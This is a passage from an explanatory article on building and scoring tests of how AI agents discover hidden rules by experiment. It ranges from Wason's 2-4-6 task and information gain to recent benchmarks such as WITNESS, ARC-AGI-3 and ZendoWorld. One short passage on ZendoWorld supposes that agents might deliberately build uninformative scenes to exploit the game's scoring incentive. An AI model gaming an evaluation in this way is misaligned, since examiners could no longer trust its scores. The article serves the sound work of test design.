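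Subjects can easily skip the idle rounds, which show that Y halves by itself. Y was 20 both before and after round 3, so a subject who didn't know about the halving would conclude that A has no effect on Y. If the subject raised A and B together, it would see only their combined effect on Y and would need another round to separate them. A subject who knows all the weights can hit a target immediately. From X = 30 and Y = 40, setting both inputs to 10 gives X = 50 and Y = 60.

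PISA, the OECD's international survey of school students, included problems of this general kind in 2012. It tested 15-year-olds in more than 40 countries (Greiff and Martin, 2014, *What you see is what you (don't) get*). The students explored systems such as simple ticket machines and MP3 players. Dörner and Funke explain that small systems suited the survey because the tasks had to fit into the school timetable and the designers needed many of them.

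### What small systems leave out

Funke and colleagues, who had helped develop both Tailorshop and the small systems, thought others were claiming too much for the small ones. MicroDYN has no random term, and changing one input at a time solves practically every system in it. One study found a correlation of 0.97 between using this strategy and learning how the systems worked, which suggests that the exploration part of the test measures little beyond whether someone uses the strategy. Funke and colleagues suspected a "bloated specific", which looks like a broad ability but arises because the questions are nearly identical. They pointed out that a consultant can hardly restructure a company by varying one thing at a time.

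Greiff and colleagues replied that the same criticism would apply to any test built on clear principles. Matrix puzzles, in which people complete a pattern of shapes, also resemble one another, yet they are among the best-supported tests in psychology. The researchers also argued that many short, independent tasks give a far more reliable score than a single long task.

They are right about reliability, and similar questions are not a fault in themselves. But matrix puzzles are respected because they predict many other things, and there is less evidence that MicroDYN does. In the disputed 2015 study, its correlation with science grades was 0.13 after allowing for reasoning ability, against 0.12 for Tailorshop, and neither figure was statistically significant. In two other studies, Tailorshop's correlations with job performance ratings were somewhat higher, at 0.22 and 0.29. Kretzschmar (2017),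 in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough*, concluded that the design of the 2015 study could not show which kind of test was more valid.

The safest test of agents uses many small worlds that can't all be solved with the same strategy. The examiner can check this with a short script that varies one input at a time, run on every world. If the script solves nearly all of them, a high score shows only that an agent found that strategy and doesn't establish a general ability to discover rules.

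### Worlds built for language models

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RULEARN, a set of 300 hand-written text puzzles that allow the agent at most 15 actions each. In one type, the agent chooses values of x and works out the unknown coefficients of some functions. In another, it is locked in an art gallery and needs a three-digit code, whose digits are the numbers of watercolours, oils and acrylics of a certain colour. In the third, it feeds pairs of letter strings into a "reactor", works out how the reactor combines them (AB and CDE might give CDABE, for example), and has to produce a target string.

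A hidden world can end up testing something other than discovery, as the reactor puzzles did. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved only 30% of them even when He and colleagues told it the rule. People who had to find the rule themselves solved 68% of a sample. The model evidently had trouble manipulating letters, so its failures are weak evidence about how well it searches for rules.

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has four kinds of longer tasks. The agent switches on a set of lights linked by hidden logic, trades shares whose prices follow hidden factors, runs a power grid in which wind and solar output follow hidden cycles, or repairs a software project whose packages have hidden dependencies. The standard set has 120 tasks, each limited to 120 or 200 steps, and tasks in a harder set can exceed 1,000 steps. The rules stay fixed within an episode but vary between episodes.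 The random fluctuations are fixed in advance, so every agent faces the same ones.

People did better than the best model on some kinds of task but not on others. On the lights, people succeeded in 82% of attempts and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in 44%. On the power grid, people succeeded in 25% and the same model in 30%. An average over all four kinds of task would hide this difference, so it makes sense to report each separately.

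A model that explores a faithful simulation of gravity can recite Newton's law without discovering it, so knowledge of real physics causes the same problem as a business degree did in Tailorshop. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) therefore simulates 22 worlds with altered laws. Gravity may weaken with distance in an unfamiliar way, invisible particles may pull on the visible ones, or a force may periodically reverse. The agent places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives slightly noisy positions. At the end it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new trajectories, and it passes only if both are good enough.

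The best of the eleven models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. Even the strongest models failed on worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. MicroDYN cannot test whether a subject can discover hidden structure, because the subject sees every variable. Discovering that a variable exists is a different task from finding its weight, and probably a harder one.

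*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) begins with a room that has ordinary physics, then changes one law in each of the next fourteen scenes. An examiner can use an unaltered scene like the first to catch an agent that reports strange laws even when there are none.

### Checking a rule before the test

A rule that sounds fine may be ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to find. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full set of checks for these problems. In its puzzles, the agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. For example, a rule might be that the path must visit every dot.

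The automated pipeline writes two separate programs for the rule from the same description and compares their results for the possible paths across a set of test boards. If the results differ, for example because the programs treat a dot on the starting square differently, the pipeline revises the programs for up to four rounds and rejects the rule if the results still differ. This catches ambiguous descriptions, but it is less reliable if the same language model writes both programs, because the model may make the same mistake twice.

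The pipeline then removes the rule and counts the valid paths again. The count must increase, both when the pipeline tests the rule and on each level it keeps. If every route to the goal passes through the dots anyway, the count stays the same, and an agent could solve the level without knowing the rule. An increase from 99 paths to 100 would meet this requirement even though the rule would be almost irrelevant, so the pipeline also discards levels that random play or simple strategies can win.

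Levels also have to provide counterexamples to likely wrong rules. For example, an agent might believe that the path must visit the dots from left to right, so at least one level must have a solution that visits them in another order. Wason's task does not guarantee such counterexamples.

Finally, a player who doesn't know the rule tries the finished game, to test whether the rule can be discovered by playing. The main text of *WITNESS* describes this player as a language model that had no part in the earlier steps, while its appendix mentions human judges. Team members who had not seen the rules also solved every level in the validation and test sets.

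The pipeline rejected 97% of candidate levels and kept 760. It rejected only five of 42 candidate rules, most often because models could not learn them. That is a questionable reason to drop a rule, because a comparison between people and models should include rules that only people can find. An examiner should drop a rule as unlearnable only if people also fail to find it.

### What random play can establish

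ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes heavier use of random play in developing a benchmark of unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells. Its developers ran programs that chose actions at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs beat no level after the opening tutorial. They also mapped the states a player could reach in a level to calculate or bound the chance of a random win, which they limited to 1 in 10,000. Tutorial levels are deliberately easier, and a random player wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

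A million steps without a win may not be enough on their own to show that a level meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. If one attempt at the level lasts 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 attempts. With no wins in n attempts, the true win rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 3 in 10,000. That bound is above the limit, so the map of states is useful.

The examiner must also check how likely random play is to win within the full action budget. *WITNESS* accepts levels that random play wins with a probability of up to 0.004. If that is the probability for a single attempt, a budget of 300 actions allows 50 attempts of six actions each, and random play would solve a level at that limit about 18% of the time.

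Even if random play fails on a level, an agent may be able to pass it without discovering the rule. A few sensible habits may be enough, as they were in the sugar factory task, so Ning and colleagues are right to test simple strategies as well as random play.

### Rules that the model has already met

Wason's task has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, so the answer is very probably in a language model's training data, and the model may recognise the puzzle before its first probe. Changing the three numbers wouldn't help much, because the model would still have learned the usual twist, that the rule is broader than it looks.

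One way to check for this problem is to ask the agent for the rule before it has done anything. When He et al. did this on RULEARN, GPT-4o's first guess was right about 30% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model had seen the puzzles, because some of them are simple enough to guess. Either way, a puzzle that an agent can solve without probing is a poor test of how it probes.

ARC Prize Foundation found a clearer sign of contamination in its earlier ARC benchmarks, where the task is to work out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The foundation gave the grids to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as numbers, without mentioning the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had seen the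 answers to the private test puzzles.

A model can benefit from contamination without having seen any answers. As the foundation explains, a developer can have a model generate puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. If the private puzzles are of the same type, the model has in effect been trained for them.

The private games of ARC-AGI-3 therefore deliberately use many mechanics that the public games don't. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models over the internet, and 55 fully private games for the foundation's competition. The semi-private games could leak because every test sends them to a company's servers. The foundation keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions.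 Schema's near-perfect score on the public games is weaker evidence about new games than the same score on private games would be, even though Schema did not replay solutions.

Outsiders can't inspect private games for faults. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are also harder than the public ones, so a model that does worse on them has not necessarily overfitted to the public games. To detect overfitting, an examiner needs public and private sets of equal difficulty, and human results can help establish whether the sets are equally hard. DiscoverPhysics has 11 public worlds and 11 private ones, which would allow this comparison if the two sets turned out to match in difficulty.

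Another approach is to keep generating new tests. OdysseyArena creates a different network of lights for each task, and Ning and colleagues can use their pipeline to replace their private games periodically. Memorising a particular network or game is then useless. Knowing how the generator works still helps, because an agent that expects the lights to follow combinations of AND and OR has less to discover than one that doesn't.

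It is also hard to be sure that a generated rule is new. The *WITNESS* pipeline compares each rule with those in its own archive, but Ning and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee the rule was absent from a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation checks whether its games are too similar by writing programs that solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. This test is more thorough than comparing descriptions, but it also covers only the games the examiner has.

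Each new edition of a test may be easier or harder than the last. To compare scores across editions, the examiner can run a few of the same models on both editions, or reuse some private games that nobody has leaked.

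## How much a good experimenter could learn

An agent that finds a third of the hidden rules in a test may be an excellent experimenter or a poor one, depending on how many the best possible experimenter would have found with the same budget. Examiners can sometimes calculate that number exactly and usually estimate it, because they know which rules were possible and what each probe would have revealed.

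### Expected information gain

Suppose someone playing Wason's game, in which 2-4-6 fits the rule, knows that the rule is one of four equally likely candidates. The table shows the answer each of four possible probes would get under each rule.

| Rule | 8-10-12 | 1-2-3 | 1-3-5 | 2-6-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | yes | no | no | no |
| Numbers rising by two | yes | no | yes | no |
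| Rising numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All even numbers | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Expected information gain (bits)** | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

*Expected information gain* is the average reduction in uncertainty about the rule that a probe will bring. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, using a quantity called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of rule i. Four equally likely rules give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and a rule that is certain gives 0. Each possible answer y to a probe d leaves some uncertainty behind, so the expected gain is the uncertainty before the probe minus the average uncertainty after it:

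$$\text{EIG}(d) = H(\text{rule}) - \sum_y P(y \mid d)\,H(\text{rule} \mid y, d)$$

The probe 1-2-3 gets a yes with probability 1/4, which leaves only "rising numbers" and no uncertainty. It gets a no with probability 3/4, which leaves three rules, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the probe gains 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The probe 1-3-5 leaves two rules with either answer, so it gains 1 bit.

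The probe 8-10-12 gives no information because it fits all four rules, as does every other triple of even numbers rising by two. Someone who believes the first rule and makes only positive tests could therefore make a hundred and still have 2 bits of uncertainty.

An experimenter can identify the rule with two probes, 1-3-5 and 2-6-10, because each rule gives a different pair of answers to them. One probe can't reliably identify it, because a yes-or-no answer only divides the rules into two groups. In general, k such probes can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules, so identifying one of 1,000 possible rules takes at least ten probes, and may take more if no available probe divides the remaining rules evenly.

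When the rule completely determines the answer, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer. It is greatest when yes and no are equally likely, so a good experimenter looks for probes with unpredictable answers. This shortcut fails when chance also affects the answer, since a coin toss is unpredictable but gives no information about the rule. If each answer had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the expected gain from testing 1-3-5 would be only 0.53 bits.

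*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) traces this way of choosing experiments to the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work. It treats the method as a special case of the *value of information*, which can also take into account how the experimenter plans to use the answer.

All these figures depend on the list of possible rules. If the true rule were "any three numbers", which is not on the list, both probes would get a yes, and the experimenter would be certain that the rule was "rising numbers". Murphy's discovery agent guards against this by checking its best model against the data and, if the error is too large, prompting a language model to suggest new candidates.

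An examiner who generates the rules can give an ideal experimenter the full list of possible rules. The agent usually has to think of the possibilities itself, so the ideal experimenter's score is an upper limit and would be an unfair pass mark.

### Which tests can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha analyzed positive and negative tests without needing a list of rules. They considered a single hypothesis and worked out which tests could refute it, depending on how the cases that fit the hypothesis overlap with those that fit the true rule. In the table, the hypothesis is always "numbers rising by two".

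| The hypothesis is... | Example of a true rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | rising numbers | never refute it | can refute it (2-4-7 gets a yes) |
| overlapping with the rule | three even numbers | can refute it (1-3-5 gets a no) | can refute it (4-6-2 gets a yes) |
| broader than the rule | even numbers rising by two | can refute it (1-3-5 gets a no) | never refute it |
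| disjoint from the rule | falling numbers | always refute it | can refute it (6-4-2 gets a yes) |
| identical to the rule | numbers rising by two | never refute it | never refute it |

The disjoint case can't arise for a sensible player of Wason's game, because the opening triple fits both the rule and any hypothesis the player is likely to form. In the last case, the player could prove the hypothesis right only by testing every possible triple.

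Klayman and Ha point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases you expect not to fit your hypothesis (negative tests) or testing the cases most likely to prove you wrong. These are the same in Wason's game but not in general. An examiner who always gives credit for negative tests will penalise an agent with a broad hypothesis for testing the cases most likely to prove that hypothesis wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) avoids this mistake in testing language models by classifying the relation between hypothesis and rule at every turn.

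People can even succeed at Wason's task while making fewer negative tests. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept his rule, rising numbers, but told people that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED". Triples that fit the rule were DAX, and all others were MED. People treated these as two rules and made positive tests of each. They were much more successful than usual, because a triple they expected to be MED could turn out to be DAX, showing that their idea of DAX was too narrow.

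### When few cases fit the rule

An experimenter usually doesn't know which row of the table applies. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are still the better choice when fewer than half of all cases fit the true rule and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the rule does.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 objects fit the rule. The hypothesis also picks out 100 objects, and 60 of these are correct. It therefore wrongly includes 40 objects and wrongly leaves out another 40. A random positive test has a 40 in 100 chance of finding an error, while a random negative test has a 40 in 900 chance, or about 4%. If t is the proportion of cases that fit the rule, and the hypothesis covers the same proportion, then

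$$\frac{\text{chance that a positive test refutes}}{\text{chance that a negative test refutes}} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

which is 9 in this example.

Wason's rule meets the first condition because only about 16% of random triples fit it. The hypothesis "rising by two" falls far short of the second because it covers almost no triples. A random negative test therefore has about a 16% chance of refuting the hypothesis, while a positive test cannot refute it.

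The best choice also depends on which errors matter. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director whose main worry is hiring incompetent people should check on applicants who seemed competent, which is a positive test. With a serious infectious disease, re-examining people who tested negative may be more important.

*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) makes a similar argument using expected information gain. It analyses another of Wason's puzzles, in which four cards show A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only a vowel with an odd number can refute the rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. In early experiments, 4% of people chose A and 7, and 46% chose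 A and 2.

To explain why A and 2 might be reasonable, Oaksford and Chater use the claim that eating tripe makes people feel sick. An investigator can ask people who have or haven't eaten tripe how they feel, or ask people who do or don't feel sick whether they have eaten it. Their method compares the possibility that everyone who eats tripe feels sick with the possibility that tripe makes no difference. The table below applies their equations to two sets of invented numbers, with both possibilities equally likely at the start.

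| Person to question | Gain in bits if 10% eat tripe and 10% of the others feel sick | Gain in bits if both figures are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ate tripe | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| feels sick | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| feels well | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| did not eat tripe | 0 | 0 |

Someone who feels well would refute the claim if they had eaten tripe. But when few people eat tripe, this person probably hasn't, and their answer will change little. Someone who feels sick can't refute the claim, but would make it considerably more likely if they had eaten tripe. Choosing the card with the 2 is like questioning the sick person. It is more informative than the logically correct choice when vowels and even numbers are both rare, and less informative when they are common.

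Critics disputed both the mathematics and the psychology of Oaksford and Chater's analysis. According to Oaksford and Chater's reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Donald Laming argued that a correct analysis of this type agrees with logic. Much of the dispute is about whether people treat the properties as rare. An examiner with an artificial world can avoid that question by counting how many cases fit each rule.

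### Finding a hidden machine by experiment

In Wason's game, trying one triple has no effect on the result of the next. In many environments, though, an action changes the state, so the same action may have a different result next time. Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* in 1956. He imagined a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter gives it inputs, watches its outputs and tries to work out how it operates.

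Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if there is no limit on how many states it might have, because another machine could always behave identically during the experiment and differently afterwards. An examiner who wants a definite answer must therefore limit the possibilities or provide some other kind of feedback.

Dana Angluin took the second approach in 1987. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) uses her framework to test AI agents. The hidden machine reads words made from the letters a and b, and accepts or rejects each one. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular word. In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits a complete description of a machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a word that one machine accepts and the other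 rejects.

A membership query is like proposing a triple in Wason's game. Announcing a rule in that game was a weak equivalence query, because Wason told students when they were wrong but gave no counterexample.

Angluin's algorithm, L*, works out the machine's states from the answers. In an example from Menaged and colleagues, the hidden machine accepts exactly the words that contain at least one b. L* first queries b, which the machine accepts, then a and the empty word, which it rejects. Because the answers differ, b and the empty word must lead to different states. The word a gets the same answer as the empty word, so L* provisionally assigns both to the same state. It then queries bb and ba, which the machine accepts, so neither letter seems to matter after a b. For its sixth query, L* submits a machine with two states, and the answer confirms that this machine is correct.

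If the description had been wrong, the counterexample would have led L* to at least one state that it had missed. A machine with n states therefore needs at most n equivalence queries. With k letters and counterexamples up to m letters long, the total number of queries grows at most in proportion to kn²m. For TTT, a newer algorithm, the limit grows as kn² + n log m. An examiner therefore has a method known to succeed within a known number of queries, which most environments lack.

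### Rules that only exhaustive search can find

For some rules, no strategy is faster than trying the possibilities one by one. A lock with a four-digit code opens for one code out of 10,000, so finding the code requires 13.3 bits of information. A wrong code rules out only itself, so the expected gain from the first try is about 0.0015 bits. If each probe could rule out half the codes, 14 probes would be enough.

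The best possible experimenter needs about 5,000 tries on average to find the code, while someone who guesses at random and forgets which codes they have tried needs 10,000. Skill therefore only halves the average number of tries, entirely by avoiding repeats. With a budget of 100 tries, a perfect experimenter would succeed 1% of the time, so an agent's failure would be almost no evidence about its ability.

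Small changes in the feedback make the problem easy. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, ten tries would always be enough. A single equivalence query would reveal the code, because a learner who submitted "no code opens this lock" would get the code back as a counterexample. Angluin's guarantees depend on such counterexamples, so they don't apply to most real systems, where nobody supplies them.

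Rules of the two types can look equally simple. In the ServiceNow system that Mishra and colleagues tested, a request counts as approved once its total goes above 1,000. If a threshold could be any of 1,024 whole numbers, an agent could find it in ten probes by halving the range each time. If instead the system approved only one exact amount out of 1,024, the examiner could still write the rule in a single line, but the agent would need about 512 probes on average.

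Before setting a budget, an examiner should therefore run the best experimenter they can build on every rule and record how many probes it needs. With a budget equal to that number, an agent would fail after one wasted probe, so a multiple of that number is fairer. The multiple should be the same for every rule, so rules that need more probes get larger budgets. Reporting success at several multiples would also show whether an agent fails outright or only needs more probes.

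If a rule behaves like a lock, the examiner should provide a clue or leave the rule out. He et al. used three-digit codes in their art gallery puzzles, but the paintings provided the digits, so a budget of 15 actions was reasonable. To find lock-like rules, the examiner can calculate the expected gain of every available probe at each stage. If much uncertainty remains but every probe has an expected gain near zero, the agent can only search.

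### Agents compared with the classic algorithms

Menaged and colleagues set budgets roughly this way. They generated 80 hidden machines, 20 in each of four size groups, and allowed twice as many queries for each machine as the better of two algorithms, L* and TTT, needed. They tested six language models. Both algorithms solved every machine.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of machines with four or five states. No model solved more than 25% of those with eight or nine states. When Gemini did solve these larger machines, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. The 46% figure is shaky because it is based on at most five successful runs, 25% of 20 machines.

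The algorithms are a useful benchmark, but an agent can sometimes use fewer queries. Gemini needed three queries to identify the machine that accepts any word containing a b, while L* needed six and TTT needed nine, even though the project page for *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* calls the algorithms "provably optimal". Gemini first submitted a machine that accepts nothing, then one that accepts everything, and guessed the rule from the two counterexamples. On 92.5% of machines, it made more equivalence queries than the algorithms' limit. This may be partly a sensible response to the scoring, which counts a query that returns a counterexample the same as one that returns only a yes or no.

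Menaged and colleagues also found a good way to tell whether a failed agent had collected too little evidence or had failed to understand what it had. They gave each failed agent's evidence to three older algorithms that learn from a fixed set of examples. They called the failure a reasoning failure if any of the algorithms could identify the machine, and a planning failure if none could. The weaker models mostly had planning failures, while the stronger ones had a larger share of reasoning failures.

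This division is approximate because the older algorithms may miss an answer that the evidence supports, or pick the right machine by luck from several that fit. An examiner can still use the method in any environment where a program can learn rules from recorded evidence.

The models also wasted queries by repeating words or proposing machines that earlier answers had already ruled out. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model did this around 20% of the time, while the classic algorithms never do it. The harness may have contributed, because it kept the queries and answers but discarded the model's reasoning after each step. L* keeps its working from one query to the next, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Cost kept the researchers from fully testing a reasoning version of GPT-5.4, so the results don't cover all the strongest models of the time.

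### Comparing experiments with the best of a random sample

Many environments have no equivalent of L*. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the best achievable experiment by sampling. It has ten simulated environments based on scientific models. In one, the agent chooses an age and learns the length of a dugong, a marine mammal, at that age. In another, it offers a person a choice between money now and more money later. After up to ten experiments, the agent has to predict new results.

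Gandhi and colleagues estimated the expected information gain of each agent's experiment about the unknown numbers in the simulation, such as an infection rate. They did the same for 100 random experiments. The *regret* is the highest of those 100 estimates minus the estimate for the agent's experiment.

The best of 100 random experiments may be much worse than the best one possible. It has a 95% chance of being among the top 3% of all experiments, but if a few rare experiments are much better than the rest, the sample will probably miss them. Low regret is therefore weaker evidence of skill in an environment with a large range of possible experiments.

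The calculation also treats the correct type of equation as already known and measures only how much an experiment would reveal about that equation's unknown numbers. An agent that doesn't yet know whether dugong growth follows a straight line or a curve may sensibly choose a different age, but the measure doesn't count what that choice would reveal about the type of equation.

GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested and predicted well in several environments. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments, so an examiner can't judge an agent's experiments by its predictions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

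After ten experiments, models often predicted better when the researchers had removed the scientific context and presented the task as unlabelled numbers. In one environment with a hidden source of signals, a model given the context assumed that the signal weakened symmetrically around the origin and did not revise this after further experiments. This matters for test design because prior knowledge, which gave some Tailorshop players an unfair advantage, can evidently also be a handicap.

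### ZendoWorld: worse than random

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) compares agents against a strong experimenter and a random one. Its environment is based on the board game Zendo, in which players build small arrangements of coloured pieces, called scenes, to discover a secret rule. Each scene has one to seven pieces, which can be blocks, wedges or pyramids. The rule might be that the number of pieces is odd, that there are more red pieces than blue ones, or that a pyramid touches an upright piece.

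The agent starts with one scene that fits the rule and one that doesn't. It then builds a scene and predicts whether it will fit. If the prediction is right, the agent may guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the agent gets a counterexample, so a guess is a kind of equivalence query, available only after a correct prediction. The game ends when the agent finds the rule or has accumulated 30 scenes.

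The researchers ran each agent five times on each of 28 rules. Their strong experimenter, the oracle, has a vision system trained on these scenes and knows the formal language used to write nearly all the rules. It searches for rules that fit the evidence, takes the two most probable, and builds a scene for which they predict different results.

The three other types of agent use general models that accept images:

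- The first type simply gives the model the pictures and asks it for scenes and rules.
- The Bayesian type keeps 25 possible rules, updates their probabilities after each scene, and chooses the most informative of ten candidate scenes.
- In the third type, the model names features that it sees in the pictures, and a program searches for rules that combine them.

| Player | Games won | Correct predictions |
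|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| People, on six of the games | 73.3% | 53.9% |
| Best results for the picture agent (GPT-5 mini) | 35.7% | 52.5% |
| Best results for the feature-search agent (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Bayesian agent with the most correct predictions (Qwen) | 15.7% | 80.7% |

The oracle is also an imperfect upper bound, because it lost every run on two of the rules, including one that its language could not express. The human figure comes from 19 people playing only six of the games, so the exact gap between people and the other players is uncertain. In those six games, however, people won at least half the time on every type of rule, while the Bayesian agent won only on the simplest type.

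The Bayesian agent predicted best but still won few games, whereas people's predictions were not much better than a coin toss. This can happen because players predicted the results for scenes they had built themselves. A perfect experimenter who always found a 1-bit probe would predict only half the answers correctly, so high accuracy can indicate uninformative experiments. For example, in a version of the game that replaced pictures with text descriptions, the Bayesian agent exactly repeated an earlier scene more than a quarter of the time with both GPT models. An examiner who wants to use prediction accuracy should choose the test cases instead of letting the agent choose them.

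The researchers also measured expected information gain directly, using the text version and GPT-5.6 Terra. The oracle's scenes averaged 0.542 bits, and scenes built at random averaged 0.392. All three model-based agents built scenes that averaged less than the random ones, with 0.245 bits for the feature-search agent and less than 0.2 for the other two.

The agents' reuse of pieces from earlier scenes can probably explain only part of the 0.147-bit gap between random scenes and the feature-search agent's scenes. Scenes with more reused pieces were less informative, but an increase of ten percentage points in reused pieces went with a loss of only 0.0085 bits. Even going from no reused pieces to all of them would correspond to a loss of only 0.085 bits.

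The list of rules used to calculate the gain may exaggerate the agents' weakness. It contains up to 20 rules that fit all the evidence so far, chosen as the most probable ones found by the examiner's own search. If every rule on the list predicts the same answer for a scene, that scene scores zero, even if it would decide between two ideas the agent is considering. The oracle has an advantage because it finds its candidate rules by a very similar search. Random scenes don't have this advantage, so the list can't easily explain why they beat the agents.

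The second is an incentive in the game. An agent must make a correct prediction before it can guess a rule, so it has a reason to build a scene with an obvious answer. If its guess then fails, the counterexample may be very informative, but the measure doesn't count it, because only scenes that the agent built are included. An agent might build uninformative scenes just to get counterexamples. The low win rates suggest that the agents weren't doing this very successfully, but it can't be ruled out from the published averages.

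Text descriptions helped most of the agents considerably. With them, the picture agent using GPT-5.6 Terra won 58.6% of games, up from 33.6% but still far below the oracle's 96.4%. Both GPT models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results may understate what they can do. A future test could remove the incentive by letting agents guess the rule regardless of what they had predicted, and could also count the information in counterexamples.

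## Judging how the agent tests its hypotheses

An agent can find a hidden rule without testing anything. In number puzzles like Wason's, Jhaveri and colleagues found that GPT-4o named the right rule in 11% of games, each time on its first guess, before testing any triples. Another agent with the same score might have found every rule by experiment. An examiner with a list of possible rules can distinguish the two agents by calculating the expected information gain of their tests. Without a list, the examiner can still look at which tests each agent chose, what hypothesis it held at the time and how confident it was.

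### Changing one thing at a time

Some strategies are visible in the probes alone. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin's 81 designs differed in four properties: the shape of the figures, their colour, their number, and the number of borders around them. Each property had three values, and a typical rule was "red circles". The person saw one design that fitted, then pointed to others and learned whether they fitted too. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956), in *A Study of Thinking*, described four strategies:

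- In conservative focusing, the person keeps the first fitting design as a reference and changes one property at a time. If the design stops fitting when red becomes green, colour matters.
- In focus gambling, the person changes several properties at once. A yes shows that none of them matters, but a no doesn't show which one does.
- In simultaneous scanning, the person keeps all the remaining rules in mind and picks the design that will eliminate the most.
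- In successive scanning, the person tests one rule at a time, usually with designs that fit it. Wason's unsuccessful students did much the same.

The first fitting design leaves 16 possible rules, because each of the four properties either matters or doesn't (including the rule that every design fits). Conservative focusing always finds the answer in four probes, and no strategy can guarantee fewer. If each property is as likely to matter as not, changing one gains an average of 1 bit of information and changing two at once gains 0.81. If each property has only a one-in-five chance of mattering, changing one gains 0.72 bits and changing two gains 0.94. Gambling therefore makes sense when most properties probably don't matter.

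Conservative focusing is a case of the *control-of-variables strategy*, which means comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, studied how 87 children aged seven to ten learn it. In one task, a child had to find out whether a spring's length affects how far it stretches. The child picked two of eight springs, which differed in length, coil width and wire thickness, and hung a heavy or a light weight on each. In a good comparison, the springs differed only in length and held equal weights. If the eight springs covered every combination, a child choosing at random would make a good comparison once in 14 tries, so evidence of skill requires a higher rate than that.

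Some children were taught the strategy and also answered questions about why they chose each comparison and what it showed. Others got only the questions, or neither. The children who were taught the strategy learned it and used it on new tasks, but the questions alone did not help. Chen and Klahr point out that a badly designed experiment usually gives no sign of being bad, since the springs stretch whether or not the comparison is a good one.

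A short script can score an agent's use of this strategy by counting how many things changed between the two cases the agent compared. The score can mislead when causes work only in combination, as they do in some "blicket" tasks. In these tasks, which come from research on children, a machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Under an OR rule any one blicket is enough, and under an AND rule all the blickets must be on the machine.

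Suppose that two of four objects are blickets and the rule is AND. Someone who tries each object alone will see the machine stay off four times. Someone who starts with all four objects and removes one at a time, putting it back before removing the next, will identify both blickets, because the machine turns off whenever a blicket is missing. Under an OR rule, only the first method identifies them. Both people control their variables perfectly, so the examiner also has to look at which objects they started with.

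Language-model agents seem to have more trouble with AND rules than with OR rules. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that these agents reliably inferred OR rules but failed on AND rules, much as human adults do. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) attributes the adults' failures to the design of earlier experiments, which showed people the evidence instead of letting them choose their own tests. In its own comparison, language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their tests, and they did worse on AND rules than the best human explorers, who are a higher standard than typical people.

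The number of tests an agent runs is a poor guide to how well it tests its hypotheses. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children averaged 12.45 actions with an AND machine and 12.39 with an OR machine.

### Four measures of a session

Other measures require the agent's hypothesis at each turn. Here is an invented session of Wason's task, in which the rule is "rising numbers":

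| Hypothesis | Confidence | Relation to the rule | Probe | Type of test | Fits? | Refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers rising by two | 70% | narrower | 8-10-12 | positive | yes | no |
| even numbers rising by two | 80% | narrower | 1-3-5 | negative | yes | yes |
| equal gaps | 80% | overlapping | 9-6-3 | positive | no | yes |
| rising with equal gaps | 80% | narrower | 7-5-1 | negative | no | no |
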